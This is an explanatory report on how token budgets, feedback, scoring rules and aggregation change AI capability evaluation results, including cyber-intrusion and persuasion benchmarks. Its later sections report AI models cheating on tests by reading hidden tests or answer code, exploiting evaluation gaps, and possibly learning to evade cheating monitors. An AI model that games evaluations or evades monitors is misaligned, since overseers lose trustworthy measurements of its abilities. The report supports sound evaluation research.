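The table shows how much the average score on the five main benchmarks rose when the budget increased from the largest in common use to the largest in the study. The last column uses those averages to roughly estimate the gains on the same scale as g.

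| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software problems | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
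| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the budget above the usual level can improve scores on the two software benchmarks only a little. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but on TerminalBench the gain is small mainly because the budget grew by little more than a third. TerminalBench scores were rising faster per tenfold increase in budget than scores on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six AI models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

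The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 problems. These problems are public, so some may be in the training data of newer AI models. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models.

On HealthBench, the scores of all six AI models levelled off before 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that more tokens could not supply, or the scaffold may not have suited the task. The automated grader was also inconsistent, which could have hidden small improvements. Humanity's Last Exam also depends on expert knowledge, but scores on it kept rising well past the usual budget. An evaluator therefore can't assume that scores on a written biology test will level off early because it depends on expert knowledge, and would need to measure how they change with the token budget.

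The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this and related work, reports a larger gain for software than McFadyen and colleagues found. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. However, 1 million tokens is near the bottom of the range that published evaluations use for these benchmarks, whereas McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of that range. Both results would follow if scores rise steeply between 1 million and several million tokens, and slowly after that. The institute does not specify whether the 25% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. For an AI model that scored 50% with 1 million tokens, a relative increase would bring the score to about 63%, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 75%.

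The lower baseline is probably more relevant for many published scores. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to a 3.3-hour time limit, but the median limit for its tasks is 15 minutes. SWE-Bench Pro's creators stopped AI models after 50 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate at about 473,000 tokens. Evaluations with limits like these would have missed much more than the table suggests.

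### Gains in cyber tests

The institute's cyber benchmarks are more directly relevant to dangerous capabilities. They are the set of 71 self-contained hacking challenges and The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network on which the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview. The network has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The AI model starts inside the network without login details and has to explore it, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, and finally copy data from a protected database. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones.

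No AI model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. When the AI Security Institute first tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the average number of completed steps was still rising at the 100-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues used results from a newer version, whose average levelled off before that limit, with most of the attack completed. The average for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but at far fewer steps. A plateau can therefore mean that a model has almost finished the task or that it is stuck near the beginning.

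In the self-contained challenges, AI models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Overall success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this pattern in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by looking at individual tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between attempts, so success is rare below a certain budget and much more common above it. That threshold differs from task to task, so as the budget grows, models can solve a few more tasks at a time and the average success rate rises smoothly.

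Longer tasks tend to need more tokens. The institute compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person would need, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The two rose roughly in proportion, though with a lot of variation. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most for estimating a time horizon.

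The institute estimates that the 80% time horizon of the most capable AI models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the finding that horizons rise. The longest task in the suite the AI Security Institute described in May 2026 took 12 hours, so a 14-hour estimate goes beyond the tasks tested. At that time, the institute also could not calculate horizons without the smaller cap. Its later estimates use a statistical method that penalises extreme curves. This method can produce a finite horizon even when an AI model solves nearly every task, but the estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

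The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For AI models released over the past year, the institute's fitted trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The institute does not convert this into a doubling time, and its earlier estimate of 4.7 months is not a suitable basis for doing so, because it used the smaller budget and covered a longer period, starting in late 2024. When the institute left out one AI model at a time, that earlier estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which changes the slope by no more than about 15%. The budget therefore seems to affect the trend much more than the inclusion of any single model.

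A steeper trend means that newer AI models gain more from a large budget than older ones did. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement: solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more consistently, and using fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and were more consistent on all except HealthBench. Token savings were less regular and were largest in the hacking challenges, where the fitted results imply that the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the tasks it could solve.

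*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives some contrary evidence, with no consistent trend over time in the gain per additional token. The difference may come from the choice of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores rose more steeply with extra tokens for newer AI models in the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but found little sign of this on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's analysis also shows that the largest useful token budget has grown. An evaluator who keeps the same cap from year to year could therefore miss more of each new model's ability even if the gain per token stays constant.

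### Resubmission and feedback

A large budget helps partly because the model can try another answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing more than one submission raised the success rate by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all of the gain came within the first few submissions on most of these benchmarks, but it took 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

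Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25 points when the AI model was told whether each answer was correct, compared with 9 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

Even without feedback, the scoring helped the AI model somewhat, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Suppose a model submits a wrong answer, then the right one, and then another wrong one. This rule counts the attempt as a success, although the model abandoned the right answer and a user would probably receive a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission would count it as a failure.

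McFadyen and colleagues applied these stricter rules to the attempts without feedback, which lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept a correct answer once they had found it. That can be true only when the last submission is the one credited. In their results, the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 13 points after the first submission, so crediting only the first would have lowered it by that amount.

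A dangerous-capability evaluation should credit the model's best submission if an attacker could recognise which one it was. An attacker with five exploits can run them all and keep the one that works. But someone with five plans for producing a toxin might have no safe or cheap way to find out which is correct, so crediting the best plan would overstate how much the AI model had helped. A pilot test by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a second AI model can often pick out the best answer on some benchmarks, which would make the second case more like the first.

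Allowing more answers also gives an unreliable grader more chances to accept a wrong one. The researchers compared their automated grader on Humanity's Last Exam with two stronger AI models and found that it accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, grading errors over ten tries would raise the success rate by at most half a percentage point, far too little to explain the gains.

### One long attempt or several short ones

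An evaluator who allows 10 million tokens per task can use them for one long attempt or for ten attempts of 1 million each. A single long attempt, known as serial computation, gives the AI model time to explore, detect mistakes and build on partial progress. Several separate attempts, known as parallel computation, let it start over, which helps when it tends to commit early to a bad approach.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing the same total budget among one, two, five or ten attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. With the largest budgets, the average success rate changed as follows:

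| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |

Dividing the budget among several attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an AI model loses little by starting again. On the other three, the model has to set up its work again for each attempt, and ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With a smaller budget, each attempt was too short to make much progress. Newer models benefited less from dividing the budget, and three of them, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

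The comparison probably favours the shorter attempts, because the single attempt often left most of its token allowance unused. On HealthBench, for example, virtually every attempt ended because the AI model had started to repeat itself. Ten fresh starts could use the tokens that the single attempt left. The table therefore shows the effect of dividing the same total allowance, even though the amount of computation actually used could differ.

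Two other studies reach different conclusions about which approach is more efficient. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested an AI model on competitive programming problems, using up to 7.6 million tokens per problem. Repeatedly checking and improving one solution gave better results than generating separate solutions at every budget. Combining the two gave the best results, with 16 rounds of checking in each of up to 16 parallel attempts.

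*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers a wider range of budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures progress in Elo points, a rating scale from chess in which a 400-point advantage means 10 to 1 odds of doing better. Using ten times the budget for separate attempts and keeping the best adds exactly 400 points, because the best of eleven equivalent attempts is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the eleventh. Overall, every AI system in the study gained less than that per tenfold increase at the largest budgets, so long attempts were still making progress, but more slowly than fresh starts would have.

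The results are compatible if long attempts are more efficient than multiple shorter ones up to some token budget and less efficient beyond it. An evaluator who wants to know the most an AI model can do would then give each attempt that many tokens and use the remaining tokens for more attempts. The right budget per attempt depends on the task and the model. On The Last Ones, for example, three attempts of 10 million tokens could not have replaced one of 30 million, because no model completed the attack within 10 million.

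### Are large budgets and feedback realistic?

These tests may give AI models more computation and information than a real attacker would have. If so, the higher scores would exaggerate the danger.

The cost of computation is a weak reason to dismiss the cybersecurity results. At the institute's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An attacker may need many attempts, so Irregular prefers to measure the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, a success costs $200, which even a poorly funded criminal could afford. Prices per token have also been falling, so a token budget that only a government can afford today may become widely affordable while the model is still in use.

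Small budgets remain useful for estimating what attackers with less money can do. A model that needs 50 million tokens for an attack is less dangerous when used by a casual user than one that needs 500,000. Evaluators can cover both small and large budgets by publishing the whole success curve.

Whether feedback is realistic depends on the task. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually see whether the attempt worked, because a successful exploit gives access to files or commands that were previously out of reach. In the institute's hacking challenges, the AI model learned only whether it had completed the task, which is close to what an attacker would know.

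But a real attacker cannot always keep trying, because a failed exploit may crash the target or alert its defenders. The institute's simulated networks have no penalty for either. Unlimited retries are more realistic when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software than when the target is a closely monitored network.

An AI model doing AI research can often measure its own progress, for example by checking whether a change makes a program faster. This feedback is realistic, but each check may require an expensive experiment. METR therefore recommends counting the cost of experiments as well as tokens. Limiting only tokens could make the work look cheaper than it would be.

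Immediate feedback is hardest to justify in biology and chemistry tests. A person who follows an AI model's laboratory instructions may wait days to learn that the instructions failed, and may not learn why. Telling the model at once that its answer is wrong gives it information that neither it nor its user would have in practice. The results from Humanity's Last Exam suggest that this could affect scores a great deal, because feedback nearly tripled the gain from resubmission. For written biology tests, scoring the model's final answer without giving it feedback would better reflect the help that an attacker would receive.

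### Choosing a budget

METR suggests that a score at one fixed budget is enough if the curve of success rate against budget is nearly flat around that point. If the curve is still rising, the evaluator needs to report how the score changes with the budget. The AI Security Institute is working on a related idea called "minimum informative budgets". The evaluator increases the budget until the AI model stops solving new tasks, and treats a low score as evidence of low capability only if the budget has reached that level. This would rule out the simplest explanation for a failure, that the model ran out of tokens, though a better scaffold or a much larger budget might still raise the score.

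Irregular's cost per success gives another way to choose a stopping point. It is high when the budget is too small for the AI model to succeed, falls as successes become more common, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The institute suggests setting the budget near the lowest point of this curve. This is reasonable for estimating an attack's cost, but it could miss attacks that are possible but expensive. A government that wants access to one particular network may be willing to pay far more than the most economical amount. In the institute's own example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, an increase that could take it past a capability threshold.

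Large budgets are expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues studied required five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt. They found that 20 attempts stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of AI models apart. But they could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve with the full budget. Smaller tests may therefore show that a new model is better than its predecessor, but threshold decisions often depend on whether the new model can do something that no earlier model could.

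Evaluators can also save computation by making fewer attempts where the result is already clear. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise or stable enough. In trials on public mathematics, science and writing benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts with little effect on the scores. The savings may be smaller for long cyberattacks, where evaluators already make only a few attempts. The program requires more data before stopping when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important result in a safety test.

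Readers often cannot tell whether the budget behind a published score was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% did not report a token budget, 77% did not report a time limit, and 46% did not report how many answers the AI model could submit.

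## How much does the scoring rule change the result?

The evaluator records what the AI model did in each attempt, including its commands, its answers and the final state of the test system. The scoring rule turns this record into a pass, a fail or a partial score. Different rules can give very different results from the same record. In June 2026, one set of attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of about 11 hours under one rule and more than 270 hours under another.

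### Full or partial credit

Pass-or-fail scoring suits a harm that requires complete success. An attacker who gets through 25 of the 32 steps on the AI Security Institute's simulated network has not taken it over. But partial credit can show progress before any AI model completes the task, which gives a developer more time to prepare safeguards. The evaluator has to decide how much credit each step gets. If every step gets equal credit, an easy first step counts as much as a difficult last one. Counting the network's nine milestones instead of its 32 steps could also give a different percentage.

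Persuasion tests use more varied partial scores. Developers run these tests because AI models might help with fraud or political manipulation. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 AI models. In most of these tests, a second AI model plays the target.

In one method, MakeMePay, the AI model plays a con artist and asks a target with $100 for a donation. The score is the average amount donated, so a model that gets $100 from one target in ten scores the same as a model that gets $10 from every target, although their success rates are 10% and 100%. In another method, the target rates its support for a claim on a five-point scale before and after the conversation, and the score is the change divided by the largest change possible in that direction. Moving a target from 3 to 4 scores 0.5,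 while moving one from 1 to 2 scores 0.25. In a third method, an AI judge rates how effective the persuasion was, regardless of whether the target agreed to the request.

The best scoring rule depends on the harm. Small sums from many victims can add up to a serious fraud, so the average amount is a reasonable score for that threat. If the attacker wants an employee to reveal a password, a half-convinced target is no use, so the score should count only the targets who reveal it.

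### Automatic tests, people and AI graders

A program can check whether an AI model has retrieved a hidden string or whether its code passes a set of tests. Automatic scoring takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but it limits the evaluation to tasks whose success a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work for this reason. Code can pass every test and still be too disorganised to use, and METR found that AI models' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

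The scoring rule matters for evaluations of AI research, which involves judgment as well as programming. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evidence on such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new evaluations that AI models had designed in one task and considered none of them useful. The models' scores kept rising exponentially on some tasks with automatic checks. The two kinds of task differ in content as well as scoring, so the contrast doesn't show how much the scoring rule alone contributes. But it suggests that an evaluator using only automatic tests would overestimate how much of a researcher's job an AI model can do.

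People can judge open-ended work, but they are expensive and do not always agree. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that colleagues may disagree about whether a real task was done well. Many evaluators therefore use another AI model as the grader, which raises the question of how closely its verdicts match people's.

Dementaviciute and colleagues could check this for one of their methods. In that method, an AI model explains why one of two arguments is better, and the grader compares its explanation with a reference text. The grader, GPT-4o, agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

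κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for GPT-4 Turbo, the grader in the original study. Replacing the grader can therefore change how well the scores match human judgment.

The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 regrade the results of three methods. They compared the two graders' rankings of the AI models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was at least 0.97 for two methods and 0.73 for the third. As with scaffolds, graders who rank the models similarly can still disagree about whether a score exceeds a capability threshold, because one may be more lenient.

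These results may not apply to biology, where a grader needs to notice errors of fact. In OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which a grader of written protocols also has to do. Newer models may well be better at this, but Newsroom America reports that AI models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests. An evaluator who uses an AI grader for biology should therefore have experts grade a sample of the same answers.

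The effect of grading errors depends on how often the AI model really succeeds. If p is the true success rate, m is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the reported success rate is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. An AI model that really succeeds 80% of the time gets a score of 73%, which is fairly close. A model that really succeeds 2% of the time gets 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of its passes are wrong answers. This is a serious problem for tests in which rare successes matter most. Hacking challenges mostly avoid it, because passing requires submitting a hidden string that an AI model is very unlikely to guess.

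### Faulty tests and broken attempts

Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Suppose 10% of the tasks in a benchmark have tests that no correct solution can pass. An AI model that can solve 30% of the tasks would score 27%, and faulty tests would cause only about 4% of its failures. A model that can solve 95% would score 85.5%, and faulty tests would cause about two-thirds of its failures. Faulty tests therefore lower the scores of the strongest models most, and those models are usually the ones close to a threshold.

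Evaluators can find many such faults by having people attempt the tasks. A successful attempt shows that a correct solution can pass. METR has people attempt most of its tasks, mainly to measure how long the tasks take them, and gives them the same instructions as the AI models. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and relies on expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. When METR updated its suite to Time Horizon 1.1, it removed some tasks it had found to be flawed, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

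Sometimes the task is sound but the attempt goes wrong, for example because the AI model refuses, a server crashes or the model breaks the rules. Let c be the share of attempts spoiled in this way, h the success rate in the remaining attempts, and r the rate at which the spoiled attempts would have succeeded if nothing had spoiled them. The success rate the evaluator wants to know is

(1 − c)h + cr

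The evaluator knows c and h but not r, so each scoring rule assumes a value for r. Counting spoiled attempts as failures assumes r is 0, and counting them as successes assumes it is 1. Discarding them assumes r equals h, meaning they would have succeeded as often as the others. If 30% of attempts are spoiled and half of the rest succeed, the three rules give success rates of 35%, 65% and 50% respectively.

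METR avoids the assumption by restarting attempts when its equipment fails, but some faults remain. According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes could have been 161 minutes without spurious failures. This 18% increase is much smaller than the effects of the token budget.

Unfinished attempts raise the same problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's newest simulated network in all 12 attempts, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every attempt it finished. If GPT-6 Astra had finished nine of 12 attempts, its success rate would be 100% excluding the unfinished attempts, or 75% counting them as failures.

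### Refusals and the persuasion tests

Refusals spoil attempts less randomly than crashes do, because an AI model tends to refuse the tasks that look most harmful. Evaluators have no common rule for handling refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues took seven of their nine methods from academic studies, and five of those studies did not mention refusals.

The nine methods ranked the 15 AI models very differently, and seven models came first on at least one method. The average rank correlation between two methods was 0.25, excluding one method whose results were too unstable, largely because the researchers had limited each message to 512 tokens. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00, compared with 0.35 among the other ten. One method's ranking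 would therefore tell a developer or regulator who cares mainly about the most capable models little about another's.

In the main results, a refusal scored zero. Excluding refused and empty attempts instead raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, with a 95% interval for the increase of 0.06 to 0.14. Most of the increase came from a few cases in which an AI model refused nearly everything. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every round of a game in which it had to trick the target into saying a secret word. It ranked in the top two on four of the five methods that used honest argument, but in the bottom two on all three reliable methods that involved manipulation.

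These figures cover only open refusals. An AI model can also appear to attempt the task while doing something else, which is harder to detect. In one method, the model had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. Across all 15 models, the combined rate of refusals and corrections ranged from 12% to 84%, and models with higher rates had lower scores.

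Counting only the paragraphs that supported the claim changed the ranking completely. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all models. The method's average correlation with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38. Before the change, a low score mostly reflected unwillingness to deceive, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a lack of ability.

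The 91% figure may overestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol could do if it always complied. The model supported the false claim in only about a third of its paragraphs, perhaps the ones where the claim was easiest to defend. Testing a helpful-only version would give a better estimate, but outside researchers usually have access only to the released model.

The treatment of refusals explains only part of the disagreement between methods, since the average correlation was still only 0.34 with refusals excluded. The researchers grouped the methods in 18 ways to look for other causes. The type of task, especially whether it involved honest argument or manipulation, seemed to matter more than how a method measured success. However, there were only eight methods, and none of these patterns remained statistically significant after correction for the number of groupings. All the targets were AI models, and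 people might respond differently.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule makes the largest known difference when a model breaks the rules of a task. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 software tasks and published a summary in June 2026. METR normally runs six attempts at each task. An automatic search and METR's staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them before METR changes any scores.

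METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or found hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

The table shows the time horizon at 50% success under three scoring rules.

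| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest and far outside the interval that METR calculated under its usual rule. That interval covers sampling error but not the choice of scoring rule. The ratio is only a rough measure of the scoring rule's effect, because METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or longer. With six attempts at each, there are only 30 attempts at tasks of that length. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to success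 rates on tasks of different lengths, and with so few long tasks, rescoring a few attempts can change the estimate a lot.

Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. A strong AI model solves nearly all the short tasks, so only the long ones can show where its success rate falls to 50%. The model also has more reason to cheat on the long tasks if it cannot solve them honestly. If it cheats in all six attempts at a task, discarding them leaves no data for that task. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

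Other evidence suggests that cheating is common on long tasks. At least 16% of successful attempts at tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to an online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

The attempts that remain after discarding those with cheating may also be unrepresentative. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, most of the discarded attempts would otherwise have failed, and METR's usual rule would be nearly right. If it cheated whenever cheating was quicker, some of those attempts would have succeeded without it, and the usual rule's result would be too low. METR could test this by fixing the loopholes and repeating the attempts, but the model might then find new ones.

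METR did not accept any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks.

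The conclusion is plausible because fully automating AI research is much harder than scoring well on these tasks. But the evidence for it is weaker than a successful measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, and cheating could have affected them too. The trend shows what to expect from a typical new model, so it is least useful for detecting an unusually large advance. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

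The scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as the result for Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos Preview. If cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both. Lee notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the order was uncertain in any case.

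An earlier OpenAI model may have shown a smaller version of the same effect. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the model a time horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 12 hours, so the scoring rule would determine which model ranks higher. These figures are much less reliable than METR's own account of GPT-5.6 Sol. They come from an AI-generated article that relies on an unnamed observer and wrongly describes a time horizon as how long an AI model can work by itself.

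Some AI models cheat far more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploited gaps in an evaluation across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% of the time. If these rates carried over to a capability test, how the scoring rule treats cheating could change Astra's success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points and Gemini's by as much as 62.8. Applying one rule to every model would therefore affect some comparisons much more than others.

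The rate of cheating attempts can also vary for the same AI model. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence it. An evaluator who states the rules more clearly may get fewer cheating attempts, so the result would depend less on how those attempts are scored.

### Does cheating show a dangerous capability?

The best argument for counting a cheating attempt as a failure is that it doesn't demonstrate the ability the task was meant to measure. An AI model that finds the expected answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can write the software. METR's human testers spent their time doing the intended work, so if the shortcut takes a person ten minutes, success by that route is not evidence that the model can do a 16-hour task. A model that cheated this way in real research would produce good test results but little useful knowledge.

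An attacker has no reason to follow an evaluator's rules, and finding a bug in a test system or extracting hidden code can require the same skills as breaking into a computer. A model that is marked as failing a programming task because it did one of these things may therefore have provided evidence about its cyber capabilities. That evidence is stronger when the exploit was difficult, and reading a file left unprotected by mistake shows very little.

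Cheating is also relevant to the risk that AI models escape human control. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes cheating in METR's evaluations among the incidents it collects about AI agents. For each incident, METR asks how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended, and what it did to avoid detection. A score of zero on the programming task would not answer these questions, which concern how the model behaves as well as what it can do.

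The two views conflict only if one score has to serve every purpose. An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure when estimating programming ability, then give the transcript to experts in cybersecurity and loss of control. Google's experts instead counted Gemini 3 Pro's two shortcuts as successes, a decision that relied on a prediction about r in the formula above.

Evaluators can also design tests with no intended method to bypass. The AI Security Institute's newest network, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route, and GPT-6.2 Astra found its own way in. In such a test, any route through the simulated company's systems can count as a success. The evaluator still needs to exclude attacks on the software that runs the test, since a real company's network would not contain that software.

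The rule for scoring cheating matters only when the evaluator detects it, because an undetected case counts as an ordinary success under every rule. METR says in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it has improved the automatic monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, but warned that later AI models that seem to misbehave much less may have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is therefore more convincing if the evaluator also plants known examples of cheating among the transcripts and reports how many the monitors and reviewers find.

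## How much does the way of combining results change the answer?

After scoring each attempt, the evaluator has to combine the scores into one result. The method they choose can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the scores. For example, they can report three successes in ten attempts as a 30% success rate or as a 92% chance of succeeding within five tries.

### Several tries at one task

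A success rate shows how often a single attempt works. An attacker who can try several times is more interested in the chance that at least one try works. Suppose an evaluator has made n attempts, of which c succeeded, and wants to know the chance of at least one success in k tries. If someone picked k of the n attempts at random, there would be C(n, k) possible selections, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of these, C(n − c, k) would contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success is therefore

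1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding in one try is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. To estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, count the ways to choose five of the ten attempts. There are 252, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives 83% for five tries if p, the success rate per try, is 30%. It is exact when the evaluator knows the true success rate, but when that rate is estimated from a few attempts, its answers are too low on average. The formula based on selections, which gives 92% here, does not have this bias. The gap between 83% and 92% is mostly due to the small sample of ten attempts. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95% interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60%, which corresponds to a 44% to 99% chance of at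 least one success in five tries.

Claude Mythos Preview had exactly this record on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, when the AI Security Institute first tested it. The institute later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The table applies the formula to both versions of Mythos Preview. Its last column shows the chance that two attempts both succeed, C(c, 2) / C(n, 2).

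| Version | Completions | One try | At least one of two | At least one of five | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tested | 3 of 10 | 30% | 53% | 92% | 7% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 60% | 87% | 100% | 33% |

The newer version is twice as likely to succeed with one try, slightly more likely with five, and five times as likely to succeed twice in a row. It scores 100% with five tries because it failed only four times, so any selection of five attempts includes a success, but five new attempts could all fail. The difference between the versions is also uncertain. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three completions in either direction would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

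The right number of tries depends on the attacker. The 30% figure applies to someone with a single chance to break into one particular network, and the 92% figure to someone who would be satisfied with any one of five equally weak networks. A government estimating how many of 1,000 such networks would fall to one attack each needs the single-try rate, which gives about 300.

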